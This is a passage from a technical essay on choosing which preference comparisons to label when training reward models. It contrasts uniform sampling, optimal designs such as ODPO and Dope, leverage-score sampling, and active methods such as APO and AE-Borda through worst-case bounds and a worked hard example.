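The worst-case gap is 1 in every row because the learner is always wrong on at least one prompt. If most labels are misleading, it learns that accuracy is bad, so it is wrong on 999 prompts and right on $b$ by accident. If most labels are correct, it is wrong only on $b$. The first 51 labels are therefore extremely useful, even though they don't change the worst-case gap.

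So the constant gap doesn't require nearly perfect labels. Das and colleagues use such labels to get a unique fit, and with it almost certain failure for the specific learner they define. The previous section's bound for arbitrary learners also holds at any $\alpha$, with a loss of at least $\alpha/2$.

The large scale also affects the contrast that Das and colleagues want to draw between uniform sampling and active selection. Their guarantee for an active rule, which always selects the comparison whose margin is most uncertain, is proportional to $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, apart from logarithms and a factor that grows with the allowed length of the weights. Here $\kappa$ is the *nonlinearity constant*, the inverse of the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins that the allowed weights can produce. It is large when some labels could be almost certain, since such labels carry little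 information. In their hard problem with $N = 1{,}000$, margins can reach 13.8, which makes $\kappa$ about a million. With 50 comparisons, $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$ is about 283, while the worst possible loss in the problem is 6.9. The guarantee is therefore too loose to limit the active rule's loss on this problem at the budgets where the uniform learner fails.

The active rule would still do well there. After one comparison in a good context, its uncertainty is highest for prompt $b$, so it selects $b$ next. With $\alpha = 2$, $\kappa$ is only 9.5 and the guarantee becomes informative at much smaller budgets.

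### Average loss or worst loss?

The average gap on the hard problem is small. With 1,000 equally common prompts, a policy that loses 6.9 on $b$ and nothing elsewhere has an average gap of 0.007. Growing the pool to 10,000 prompts raises the worst-case gap to 9.2 but lowers the average gap to 0.0009.

This is true more generally when the learner draws its prompts from the same distribution as its users. A prompt with probability $q$ escapes $T$ draws with probability $(1-q)^T$. If the policy loses $\Delta$ on it whenever it has escaped, the expected contribution to the average gap is

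$$q\,(1-q)^T\,\Delta \ \le\ \frac{\Delta}{eT}.$$

Sampling is unlikely to miss a common prompt, and a rare one adds little to the average. For a loss of 6.9 and 1,000 draws, one prompt contributes at most 0.0025 to the average, whatever $q$ is. By this measure, uniform sampling therefore has no plateau that matters unless a great many prompts each need their own samples.

Standard learning theory uses this sort of average. The dissertation *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023, not the Zhu who wrote with Jordan and Jiao) gives the usual result for a learner that labels random examples. The number of labels needed depends on how rich the learner's set of candidate rules is and on the average error $\varepsilon$ allowed, but not on how many distinct examples exist.

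Choosing examples can still speed up learning by this measure. In Zhu's standard example, a learner looks for a threshold on a line, where points above it are labelled 1 and points below it 0. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of labels proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ if the points are chosen at random, and proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ if they are chosen by binary search. For an error of 0.001, that is roughly 1,000 labels compared with 10. But Zhu adds that savings this large typically appear only with simple sets of rules and favourable noise. When noise is high, Zhu notes, a classical lower bound rules out any improvement over random sampling in general. Preference labels are often noisy, so a developer who cares only about average loss has much less reason to give up random sampling than the theorem might suggest.

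Mehta and colleagues use the stronger worst-case standard and show that meeting it need not take many more comparisons. Their active learner chooses its contexts, and for linear rewards their bound on its worst-case gap shrinks in proportion to $d\log T/\sqrt T$, which matches earlier bounds for related problems under a weaker measure of performance. A learner whose contexts are drawn at random needs many more comparisons to meet the stronger standard, as the long plateau shows.

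Zhao and Jun object to the worst-case gap on two grounds. First, it depends on a single context, so it doesn't reflect performance in the others, and the guarantees proved for it don't reflect how hard a particular problem is. Second, it doesn't depend on how the reward model orders the responses below the best one. If a prompt has three responses and the reward model identifies the best but confuses the second with the third, the gap is zero.

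The objection about order is a good one for RLHF, where the reward model scores whatever responses the language model produces during training, and the best possible response may never be among them. But it applies equally to the average gap, which also depends only on the response the policy finally picks. Instead of averaging, Zhao and Jun ask the learner to predict the better response correctly for every pair in the pool. A uniform learner that misses $b$ fails this test too, and would fail even if the mistake produced a gap of 0.01 instead of 6.9, because the test counts every mistake equally.

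Jamieson and Nowak instead average over the possible rankings that a person might hold, because some arrangements of objects force even an adaptive learner to make at least $n-1$ comparisons, and they consider those arrangements untypical. The same idea can check whether Das and colleagues' problem depends on an unlucky choice of true weights. If the pool stays the same, the true weights point in a random direction, and the labels are free of error, a learner that has seen only good contexts gets $b$ wrong for one third of all directions. The share is also one third if the feature difference on $b$ lies at 60 degrees to the others instead of 120. At 60 degrees the learner happened to be right under the weights in the previous section, but it would be wrong for people who dislike warmth strongly enough. The weights in the theorem are therefore not especially unusual, but a pool in which only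 one prompt measures an important feature may well be unusual.

Whether a rare prompt deserves attention depends first on the total harm from poor replies to it, which is the prompt's frequency in use multiplied by the loss. If an assistant answers ten million prompts a month and one in a thousand resembles the message from the bereaved user, 10,000 people get a worse reply than the assistant could have given. When a developer can estimate how much each such reply harms the user, an average that weights each prompt by its stakes measures the harm better than either the plain average or the maximum.

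The worst-case gap is more useful when the prompt frequencies are unreliable. Prompts like $b$ might make up 0.1% of the pool but 5% of what users later send, perhaps because the developer sells the assistant to a hospice. The average gap in use would then be 0.35 instead of 0.007, even with the same policy. If the worst-case gap is small, the average gap stays small under every such shift, even if someone finds the prompts on which the policy fails and sends only those.

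## How should comparisons be spread when the features are known in advance?

The uniform learner neglects $b$ because it draws prompts without using their features. In the linear model, every $z$ in the pool is available before any labels are collected, and the unweighted information matrix depends only on them. The learner can therefore calculate how precise its estimates would be under any division of the budget and pick the best one in advance.

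### Two criteria with one solution

A *design* $\pi$ gives each possible comparison $z$ a share $\pi(z)$ of the budget, and the shares add up to 1. Write

$$V(\pi) = \sum_z \pi(z)\, z z^\top, \qquad v(z,\pi) = z^\top V(\pi)^{-1} z.$$

After $T$ comparisons divided in these shares, the information matrix is $T\,V(\pi)$ and the squared uncertainty about $z$ is $v(z,\pi)/T$. We call $v(z,\pi)$ the *variance factor* of $z$. If a comparison has a factor of 10 under one design and 2 under another, the first design needs five times as many labels to predict it equally well.

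A *G-optimal* design minimizes the largest variance factor in the pool. It suits a learner judged by its worst-case gap, because it limits the variance of the least precise prediction. A *D-optimal* design maximizes the determinant of $V(\pi)$. The weights that fit the labels well form roughly an ellipsoid around the best fit, with volume proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det V(\pi)}$, so maximizing the determinant minimizes the volume of plausible weights.

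In 1960 the statisticians Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that if the feature differences span all $d$ dimensions, a design is G-optimal exactly when it is D-optimal, and its largest variance factor is exactly $d$. At least one such design uses no more than $d(d+1)/2$ different comparisons.

To sketch the proof, we first average the variance factors, weighting each by its share of the budget. This gives the trace of $V^{-1}V$, which is $d$ under every design, so the largest factor can't be below $d$. Under a D-optimal design, no factor can exceed $d$ either. If some comparison $z$ had a factor above $d$, moving a small part $\gamma$ of the budget to $z$ would increase $\log\det V$ by about $\gamma\,(v(z,\pi)-d)$, so the design would not be D-optimal.

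With the right design, $T$ comparisons reduce the squared uncertainty of every comparison in the pool to at most $d/T$, regardless of how many prompts the pool contains.

### What the optimal plan does with the unusual prompt

In the hard problem of Das and colleagues, the design only has to choose the share $q$ of the budget that goes to $b$. The determinant of $V(\pi)$ is $\tfrac34\,q(1-q)$, which is largest at $q=\tfrac12$. The variance factors are $1/q$ for $b$ and $1/(1-q)$ for the good contexts. These factors are the same for any two feature differences that point in different directions, so the 120-degree angle doesn't affect them. The factor for $b$ is $N$ under uniform sampling, where $q=1/N$, and 2 under the optimal design.

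The table gives the figures for $N=1{,}000$. Its last column shows how many labels the learner needs to reduce the standard error of the fitted margin on $b$ to 0.5 in the noisier version of the problem, where $\alpha=2$ and the margin is 1.

| Plan | Share for $b$ | Factor on $b$ | Factor in good contexts | Average factor over the pool | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.001 | 2 | about 20,000 |
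| Lowest average factor | 3.1% | 33 | 1.03 | 1.06 | about 660 |
| G- and D-optimal | 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 41 |

The optimal design is the half-and-half split from the previous section, which reduces the labels needed for $b$ by a factor of 500. In general, the reduction on this problem is a factor of $N/d$, the number of prompts divided by the number of features. But in the good contexts, the optimal design needs about twice as many labels as uniform sampling.

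The argument over averages from the previous section applies here too, as the fifth column shows. Under uniform sampling, the average factor over the pool is always $d$, because the sampling shares equal the weights in the average. A G-optimal design keeps every factor at or below $d$, so its average can't be worse than uniform sampling's, but on this pool it is no better. If only average precision matters, $b$ should get about 3% of the budget, which is 31 times its share of the pool but still far less than half.

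An optimal plan may also include no labels on the prompt that looks most worrying. Suppose a tenth of the factual questions have equally accurate responses that differ by one point of warmth, as in the earlier variation on this pool. Splitting the budget equally between accuracy and warmth then gives every feature difference in the pool, including that of $b$, a factor of 2, without any labels on $b$. Uniform sampling also does much better on this pool. Its largest factor is about 10, so it needs five times as many labels as the optimal plan, rather than 500 times as many.

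### An older warning from regression

Researchers who fit linear models to large tables of data had met the same problem years earlier. In ordinary regression each row of the table is one data point, and the *leverage score* of row $z_i$ is

$$\ell_i = z_i^\top \Big(\sum_{j=1}^N z_j z_j^\top\Big)^{-1} z_i.$$

With one comparison per context, this equals the variance factor under uniform sampling divided by $N$. In *Uniform Sampling for Matrix Approximation*, Cohen, Lee and colleagues (2014) explain that leverage scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the rank of the table, which is at most $d$. A row has a score of 1 if part of it points in a direction that no other row shares. Uniform sampling is likely to drop such a row, and they warn that this "could be disastrous" because no later calculation can recover the lost direction. Uniform sampling works well when no row has a high score.

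In the hard problem, $b$ has a score of 1 and each good context has a score of $1/999$. No score can exceed 1, so uniform sampling's variance factor is as large here as it can be for any pool of 1,000 prompts with two features and one pair per prompt. A developer can also use the scores for a quick test before buying labels. Multiplying the highest score by $N/d$ gives how many times as many labels uniform sampling needs as the optimal design to reach the same precision in its worst direction. If the result is 500, the developer should plan which pairs to label, but if it is 1.5, they could reasonably keep sampling at random.

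A learner can also sample prompts in proportion to their leverage scores. In the hard problem the scores add up to 2, so the learner picks $b$ half the time, as the optimal design requires. The two methods don't always give the same allocation, but leverage-score sampling needs no optimisation. *Improved Leverage Score Sampling for Constrained Active Linear Regression* (Gajjar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it brings the squared error of a linear regression within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the best possible using on the order of $d\log d + d/\varepsilon$ labels, however many rows there are. The learner can request all the labels in parallel.

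A simpler rule samples each row with probability proportional to its squared length. The survey *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) notes that this often works better than uniform sampling but can fail when the long rows nearly repeat one another. The rule wouldn't help here because every feature difference in the hard problem has length 1, which makes it the same as uniform sampling.

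Leverage scores don't depend on prior knowledge about the weights. Gajjar and colleagues add a penalty that lowers the score of a direction when the weights can vary only a little along it. In one of their examples, the second of two weights is known to lie between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, and the second label is just as small. The learner can skip that label and set the weight to zero at almost no loss. Similarly, a developer who knew that people gave almost no weight to warmth could leave it unmeasured and use the labels elsewhere.

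### Planning once and labelling once

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, turned the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem into a procedure for preference data, which they call ODPO. It has five steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt, compute their features, and take the difference for every pair of responses to the same prompt. With 33,000 prompts and nine responses each, as InstructGPT might have had, this gives about 1.2 million possible comparisons.
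2. Find an approximately optimal design with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. It looks for the comparison with the largest variance factor, moves to it whatever part of the budget raises the determinant most, and repeats until the largest factor is close to $d$.
3. Multiply each share by $T$ and round up to get the number of labels for each comparison.
4. Send the whole list to the labellers.
5. Fit the reward once by maximum likelihood, with a ridge penalty and a limit of 1 on the length of the weights, and choose the response with the highest fitted reward for each prompt.

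If we list all 1,000 prompts of the hard problem separately and start from equal shares, Frank–Wolfe finishes in one step. It picks $b$, which has a factor of 1,000, and moves just under half the budget to it.

In the pseudocode, Frank–Wolfe starts from equal shares, and each move shrinks all shares but one without reducing any to zero. Every comparison therefore keeps a tiny positive share, so rounding up in step 3 would require at least one label for each of the 1.2 million comparisons. A learner can avoid this by starting from a small set of comparisons that spans the feature space. If the final design uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ comparisons, rounding adds at most that many labels.

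For the guarantee, Scheid and colleagues bound the worst-case gap by the product of two quantities. One is the error in the fitted weights, measured with the information matrix, which is on the order of $\sqrt d$. The other is the largest uncertainty about any comparison, which the design keeps near $\sqrt{d/T}$. Apart from logarithms, the gap is therefore at most on the order of

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt T}$$

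with high probability, for any number of prompts. They also prove that no method can do much better in general. For $d\ge16$ and $T\ge d^2$, every way of choosing $T$ comparisons has some problem on which its gap is at least $d\,e^{-5}/(4\sqrt T)$. This lower bound applies even to a learner that reads each label before choosing the next comparison.

The two bounds depend on $d$ and $T$ in the same way, but their constants differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. With two features and 95% confidence, it takes about 16,000 comparisons for the upper bound to drop below 2, the largest gap possible under its assumptions. The upper bound is good evidence that the pool size doesn't matter, but it is too loose to be a good guide to how many comparisons to buy.

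The guarantee also assumes that neither the features nor the true weights are longer than 1. Margins then stay between $-2$ and $2$, where the slope of the logistic function is between 0.1 and 0.25, so a plan that ignores label noise loses only a constant factor. Das and colleagues' weights have length 13.8 when $N=1{,}000$, far above the limit of 1. For weights that long, an unweighted plan could waste labels on comparisons whose outcome is almost certain. This does not matter in the hard problem, because the margin is the same in every context, so weighting for noise leaves the half-and-half split unchanged.

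### Plans for rankings

Labellers often rank several responses at once, as InstructGPT's did. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to this case. Each question comes with a list of $K$ answers, and the learner chooses which lists to have ranked. The variance factor of a list is the sum of the factors of all the pairs in it. The paper proves that the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem still holds, with the same optimal value $d$ and the same limit on the number of different lists.

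Their algorithm, Dope, samples lists from the optimal design. They bound its largest squared prediction error after $n$ rounds by a multiple of $d^2/n$, up to logarithms, when labellers score each answer separately. To show that uniform sampling doesn't automatically have the same guarantee, they describe $L$ lists, only one of which contains a certain feature. For uniform sampling on these lists, the same proof gives a bound proportional to $dL/n$. The example is close to Das and colleagues', and the ratio of the two bounds, $L/d$, has the same form as the ratio $N/d$ on the hard problem.

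Mukherjee and colleagues also compared Dope with uniform sampling and other rules on two public preference datasets, counting the pairs that each learner put in the wrong order. On 2,000 questions with five answers each from the Nectar dataset, Dope needed 150 rankings to do as well as the best competitor, the active rule of Das and colleagues, did with 500. On 2,000 questions with two answers each from a dataset released by Anthropic, Dope needed 300 labels to do as well as the closest rules, including uniform sampling, did with 1,000.

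A threefold saving is worth having, but it is far from 500-fold. The experiments are hard to compare with the theorem for two reasons. The score counts mistakes over all questions, so doing badly on one prompt barely affects it. The researchers also simulated the labels from the same kind of linear model that the learner fits, which removes the most obvious way for a design to fail.

Planning takes a lot of computation when ranking a few items out of many. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten answers out of 100, and an ordinary Frank–Wolfe step would have to check them all. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024), Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues check only a random sample of the subsets at each step and move budget to the best one they find. They prove that this still converges to the optimal design. In their experiments it typically converged in about 100 steps, though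 the proof allows for many more, in proportion to the number of subsets divided by the sample size. With 161,700 subsets, it took under three minutes.

With simulated labels, their method ordered answers more accurately than uniform sampling and a clustering rule on all three datasets they tried. It also beat a second clustering rule on two of them, but that rule ran out of memory on the third, Nectar. On two datasets with real relevance rankings, their method beat uniform sampling, though those rankings were fixed and the learner saw them without noise.

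Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, replace the worst-case criterion with one that gives more weight to the directions that affect the final policy. They work with DPO and measure the policy's average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They proved that the expected loss after $n$ comparisons is proportional to

$$\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big),$$

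up to constants and once $n$ is large enough. Here $\Sigma_D$ plays the role of $V(\pi)$, the dagger marks a form of inverse, and the matrix $I$ measures how strongly each direction of the parameters changes the policy's responses, averaged over prompts. In a simulation with 200 prompts, 16 responses to each and 12 features, their design had an average loss 4% to 44% lower than Dope's, depending on the budget. Since the simulation scored exactly what their criterion targets, some advantage was to be expected. The table above shows the same effect on a small scale, where the plan for the lowest average gives $b$ 3% of the labels.

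### Coverage without feedback

A plan fixed in advance is enough to prevent the failure in Das and colleagues' theorem. With 1,000 prompts and a budget of 50 comparisons, the learner can collect 25 labels on good contexts and 25 on $b$. Labellers in the original problem pick the better response 99.9% of the time, so the policy is almost certain to be right on every prompt, whereas the uniform learner has a 90% chance of the failure in the proof. With the noisier labels, which are right 73% of the time, a majority of 25 is right with probability 0.993. The policy is then right on every prompt about 99% of the time, as long as the length limit doesn't interfere.

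The planned learner chooses all its comparisons before it uses any labels. The uniform learner can use earlier labels to choose each pair of responses, but it still fails because its prompts don't cover warmth. Uniform sampling therefore fails on this problem from a lack of coverage rather than a lack of feedback. Choosing each comparison based on earlier answers may further reduce the number needed, but the learner can avoid the constant gap without doing so.

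The learner needs to see the pool before it spends the budget. Scheid and colleagues prove this with a learner that receives one prompt at a time and must request one comparison on each. The first $T-1$ prompts all measure one feature, and the last measures another, so the learner gets a single label on the second feature, however large $T$ is. In their example, that label is wrong 12% of the time and a mistake produces a gap of 2, so no rule for choosing between responses can bring the expected gap below about 0.24.

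### When the features are wrong

The quality of a plan of this kind depends on the features it uses. Suppose the network computes accuracy but has no feature for warmth. The feature difference is then $1$ in good contexts and $-\tfrac12$ on $b$, so the optimal design allocates the whole budget to good contexts. After 50 labels, the learner is wrong about $b$, even though its uncertainty there is 0.07, half the 0.14 in good contexts.

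A uniform learner with the same features would get $b$ wrong too. But it would sometimes draw prompts like $b$ and receive labels that contradict its fit, so a developer who checked the errors could notice that something was missing. The optimal plan never includes those prompts. Random sampling doesn't depend on the features, so it is a useful check on them.

Too many features cause a different problem. Optimal designs don't change if we stretch or shrink a feature, so a direction in which responses hardly differ can receive as many labels as one in which they differ a lot. If $b$ were a corrupted file whose responses were both gibberish, the plan would still give it half the budget. A language model may also have 4,096 features in its last layer, in which case ODPO's guarantee, which requires $T\ge d^2$, would need almost 17 million comparisons. With 33,000 comparisons, the condition holds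 only for up to 181 features.

Researchers therefore compress the features first, which brings back the risk of losing one that matters. For the Nectar experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues used a random projection to reduce each text from 768 numbers to 10, then multiplied each of the question's numbers by each of the answer's to get 100 features. Thekumparampil and colleagues also used 100 features for their simulated labels, but for the real rankings they switched to an embedding with 1,024 numbers so that the features would be rich enough to reproduce the true order.

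Features can also change after the learner has made its plan, because training a reward model usually adjusts the whole network and not just the last layer. Suppose the original network uses the same feature for friendliness in jokes and in condolences. The learner may then plan to collect all its friendliness labels on jokes. If training later separates the two, the learner will have no labels on condolences, even though its original information matrix showed good coverage. Han and colleagues allow features to depend on the model's parameters, and plan with the parameters of the starting model. They prove that this plan is nearly optimal if the starting parameters are close enough to the true ones.

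One remedy is to plan in batches. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for an agent whose behaviour changes as it learns. The algorithm collects a batch of pairs of trajectories, which are records of what the agent did, and uses D-optimal design to choose which pairs to label. It then solves the design problem again for the next batch. A developer could do the same with a reward model by recomputing the features of the whole pool between batches, including those of the comparisons already labelled. The new plan would then rank condolences near the top.

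## What is gained by choosing each comparison in the light of earlier answers?

A fixed plan allocates its comparisons the same way whatever the labellers answer. A learner that uses each label to choose the next comparison can stop sampling a prompt once the answers have settled which response is better. Mehta and colleagues proved one of the early guarantees for a learner of this kind that also chooses its own prompts.

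### An uncertain prompt and a random opponent

The AE-Borda algorithm estimates each response's *Borda score*, the probability that it beats an opponent drawn uniformly at random from the responses to the same prompt. After each label, it updates these estimates using a flexible form of least squares that gives an upper and a lower limit for each score. For each prompt, it subtracts the highest lower limit among the responses from the highest upper limit, and it picks the prompt with the largest difference. It then compares that prompt's response with the highest upper limit against a random opponent.

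Suppose the two responses to one prompt have limits of 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.4. The best score on that prompt could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, a range of 0.6. On another prompt, the limits are 0.75 to 0.85 and 0.1 to 0.7. The second response also has a range of 0.6, but it can't be the best one, so the best score is uncertain by only 0.1. AE-Borda picks the first prompt. A rule based only on the widest range for a single response would treat the two prompts as tied.

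The random opponent keeps the analysis simple. Each label is then a noisy measurement of one response's Borda score, and its average is correct, so standard results on regression apply. At the end, the policy picks the response with the highest lower limit reached at any point in the run. For linear rewards, the worst-case gap is at most on the order of

$$\frac{L_1\,d\log T}{\sqrt T}$$

with high probability. The constant $L_1$ is the largest ratio, over all responses, between the reward lost by choosing a response and its shortfall in Borda score.

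Das and colleagues object to the random opponent because it wastes comparisons. In their hard problem, which has two responses per prompt, half of AE-Borda's comparisons would set a response against itself. They also reject the bound's assumption that the Borda score belongs to the same class of functions as the reward. The Borda score generally isn't linear in the features even when the reward is. A response with reward 1 and the same features on two prompts has a Borda score of 0.62 on the prompt where its only rival has reward 0, and 0.27 on the prompt where its only rival has reward 4, so no function of those features can give both scores. Giving every response to every prompt its own feature would make the assumption hold, but 1,000 prompts with two responses each would need 2,000 features.

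Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is stronger than usual, and they checked it numerically. They drew 1,000 random reward functions for each of six combinations of context and action dimensions, and compared the complexity of each with that of its Borda function. With three or more dimensions for the context, the action or both, the Borda function was always simpler. With one dimension for each, it was simpler 89% of the time, and with no context, 16% of the time. These reward functions came from a much richer class than the linear one, and the bound for that class is looser. Its factor $d\log T$ becomes $(\log T)^{d+1}$, so with three input dimensions and 10,000 comparisons the bound is about 72, before constants.

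Another objection from Das and colleagues has less force. They say that AE-Borda's benchmark is only the response that does best against a random rival, not the one that beats every rival. Under the Bradley–Terry model these are the same response, and the bound already measures the loss in true reward.

In simulations with ten random reward functions, Mehta and colleagues also ran a version of AE-Borda that chose actions by the same rule but drew contexts uniformly. After 500 comparisons, the full algorithm, which chooses its contexts too, had the lowest median and maximum loss over contexts. Choosing the contexts therefore helped by itself, but the simulations did not include a fixed optimal design, which might have helped as much.

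### How APO chooses

Das and colleagues' own algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO), chooses both responses and needs no assumption about Borda scores. It repeats the first four of these steps until the budget runs out:

1. Fit the weights by maximum likelihood to all labels so far, with their length limited to $S$. Before the first label, the fit is zero.
2. Compute the weighted information matrix $H_t = \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,z_s z_s^\top + \lambda I$, where each $p_s$ is the win probability under the current fit and $\lambda$ is a small constant.
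3. For every pair of responses to every prompt, compute the uncertainty $\sqrt{z^\top H_t^{-1} z}$, and select the pair with the largest value.
4. Buy one label for that pair.
5. After $T$ labels, average the $T$ fits from step 1 and choose the response with the highest average reward on each prompt.

With features and weights of bounded length, Das and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the worst-case gap is at most

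$$C\,S^{3/2}\sqrt{\Big(d\log\tfrac{ST}{d}+\log\tfrac{T}{\delta}\Big)\log\Big(1+\tfrac{T}{\lambda\kappa d}\Big)\,\frac{\kappa d}{T}}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant that they don't specify. Apart from logarithms and the length of the weights, this is of order $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$.

The proof starts from one prompt. Let $z$ be the feature difference between the best response and the one the policy picks, so that the loss is $z\cdot\theta^*$. The policy prefers its own pick under the averaged fit $\bar\theta$, so $z\cdot\bar\theta\le0$, and the loss is at most

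$$z\cdot(\theta^*-\bar\theta) = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T z\cdot(\theta^*-\hat\theta_t).$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds each term by the uncertainty about $z$ in round $t$ times the error of the fit, measured with $H_t$. With high probability, that error is on the order of $\sqrt d$.

APO chose the most uncertain comparison in every round, so the uncertainty about $z$ was never larger than the uncertainty about the comparison it chose, which uniform sampling does not guarantee.

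The last step is to bound the uncertainty of the chosen comparisons. Every label has a weight $p(1-p)$ of at least $1/\kappa$, so the uncertainty under the weighted matrix is at most $\sqrt\kappa$ times the uncertainty under the unweighted one. In the unweighted matrix, each comparison reduces the uncertainty in its own direction, and there are only $d$ independent directions. The squared uncertainties of all $T$ comparisons therefore add up to at most about $d\log T$, so a typical uncertainty is at most about $\sqrt{d/T}$, ignoring the logarithm. Multiplying $\sqrt d$, $\sqrt\kappa$ and $\sqrt{d/T}$ gives the bound.

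### APO on the hard problem

All feature differences in the hard problem have length 1, so APO's first choice is a tie, and if it breaks ties at random it almost certainly picks a good context. Let $w$ be the weight of that label. The squared uncertainty is now $1/(\lambda+w)$ in the good contexts, and on $b$ it is

$$\frac{1/4}{\lambda+w}+\frac{3/4}{\lambda}.$$

The value on $b$ is larger for every positive $w$, so APO picks $b$ next, whatever the first label was. If both labels favour the better response, the two terms of the log-loss are mirror images. The best fit then lies halfway between the two feature differences and has the maximum length $\alpha$, so it equals $\theta^*$. With $N=1{,}000$, both labels are right with probability 0.998.

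APO's final policy needs slightly more comparisons because it uses an average that includes the initial zero and leaves out the fit to the complete data. With a budget of two, the policy therefore uses only the first label and gets $b$ wrong. With three, the average of the fits $(\alpha,0)$ and $\theta^*$ points at exactly 30 degrees, which is a tie on $b$. With four, if the labels it uses are right, the average points at about 40 degrees and the policy is correct on every prompt. A uniform learner has a 0.4% chance of drawing $b$ in four attempts.

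APO found $b$ without feedback, as a fixed plan does, because its first two choices would have been the same for any answers.

### Why the general bound does not show this

In the hard problem with 1,000 prompts, $\kappa$ is about a million. For a pool of any size, with $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$, it is

$$\kappa = e^{\alpha}+2+e^{-\alpha} = (N-1)^2+2+\frac{1}{(N-1)^2} \approx N^2.$$

So $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$ is about $2N/\sqrt T$, and ignoring logarithms, APO's bound guarantees nothing until the budget is of order $N^2$. The factors for length make the required budget much larger. With $N=1{,}000$, 95% confidence and the unspecified constant $C$ set to 1, the full formula drops below the largest possible loss only after about 240 billion comparisons.

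The theorem about the uniform learner requires a budget far below $N$, so there is no budget at which Das and colleagues' two theorems together show that APO does better on this problem. The separation comes from following APO through the problem directly. (APO's theorem also requires the weights to add up to zero, which those in the hard problem don't. Placing the two-dimensional problem on a suitable plane in three dimensions fixes this.)

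In the noisier version, where $\kappa$ is 9.5 for every pool size, general bounds can show the separation. With $C=1$, the full bound falls below the loss of 1 after about 83,000 comparisons. In a pool of ten million prompts, a uniform learner with that budget would still have a 99% chance of not having seen $b$.

AE-Borda's bound is better on the original problem. If we place the features of each pair symmetrically around zero and add a constant feature, the Borda score becomes linear and the disputed assumption holds. Every wrong choice lowers the reward by $\log(N-1)$ and the Borda score by almost exactly $\tfrac12$, so $L_1$ is only about $2\log N$. Das and colleagues describe AE-Borda's bound as proportional to $\kappa$, which is true in the worst case but greatly overstates the bound here. In a large enough pool, Mehta and colleagues' theorem guarantees a gap of zero at budgets much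 smaller than $N$.

### A limit for every strategy

Das and colleagues, like Scheid and colleagues, prove that no way of choosing comparisons can beat the order of $d/\sqrt T$ on every problem. In their construction, each response is a list of $d$ features that are all either $-\tfrac12$ or $\tfrac12$, and every combination is available. Each true weight is either $1/\sqrt T$ or $-1/\sqrt T$. The best response matches the sign of every weight, and each sign that the policy gets wrong lowers its reward by $1/\sqrt T$.

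The proof concerns whether the labels could reveal a flip in the sign of one weight. Suppose $T=10{,}000$, so each weight is 0.01 or $-0.01$, and the learner uses all 10,000 comparisons to test one weight. The response with the higher value of that weight's feature wins 50.25% of the time if the weight is positive and 49.75% if it is negative. The expected number of wins is therefore 5,025 or 4,975, with a standard deviation of 50, so even the best guess of the sign is wrong about 31% of the time.

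A comparison can involve many weights at once, but it still can't reveal any single sign better than this. Averaged over all the sign patterns, the chance of getting a given weight wrong is at least $\tfrac14e^{-1/2}$, or 0.15, and so for some pattern the expected gap is at least $0.15\,d/\sqrt T$. (The published constant is twice as large because the last step counts each wrong sign as $2/\sqrt T$. This doesn't affect the rate.)

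The argument works with a single prompt. When all prompts are alike, the uniform learner loses nothing by drawing them at random, so the theorem's limit applies equally to it and to APO. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* reports a similar limit for learners that observe rewards directly. Choosing contexts doesn't improve the best worst-case rate, although it can speed up learning on particular problems.

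Fixed designs already achieve $d/\sqrt T$ when the weights are short, so using earlier labels to choose comparisons can't improve the worst-case rate there. It can still help when the weights are long or the problem is easier than the worst case.

### When the best comparison depends on the reward

Suppose a learner wants to measure the weight $\theta$ on accuracy, and it can buy comparisons in which the responses differ by 1 point or by 3. The information in a label is the squared difference multiplied by $p(1-p)$:

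| True weight | Information from a 1-point difference | Information from a 3-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.0011 |

If the weight is 1, the larger difference gives twice as much information, but if the weight is 3, the smaller difference gives about 40 times as much. No plan made before the first label can be best in both cases. Splitting the budget equally between the two wastes at most half of it here, so feedback can reduce the number of comparisons needed by at most a factor of two. A fixed plan can waste more when it has to divide the budget among many kinds of comparison.

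APO adjusts for this through the factor $p(1-p)$, which it recalculates after every label. Roy and colleagues also choose pairs using uncertainties estimated from earlier answers, and designed their method for labels that arrive in batches.

### Leaving settled comparisons alone

APO never considers whether an uncertain margin could change the policy's choice. If a margin is probably between 2 and 6, its range is wide but its sign is clear. Zhao and Jun would rather spend the label on a margin between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. If the true weights were known, their ideal shares $\pi$ would minimise

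$$\max_z \frac{z^\top H(\pi)^{-1}z}{(z\cdot\theta^*)^2},$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the information matrix with weights for label noise. Without the denominator and the noise weights, this would be the G-optimal criterion. The denominator means that a comparison needs high precision only if its margin is close to zero.

Because the true weights are unknown, Zhao and Jun's algorithm works in rounds. It starts with a G-optimal design to get a first fit. In each round, it computes a new design for the unsettled comparisons, buys the labels, refits the weights and removes every comparison whose fitted margin is above a threshold, which it then halves. They also give a simpler rule that buys one label at a time, always for the comparison with the largest value of

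$$\text{half the width of the range} - |\text{fitted margin}|.$$

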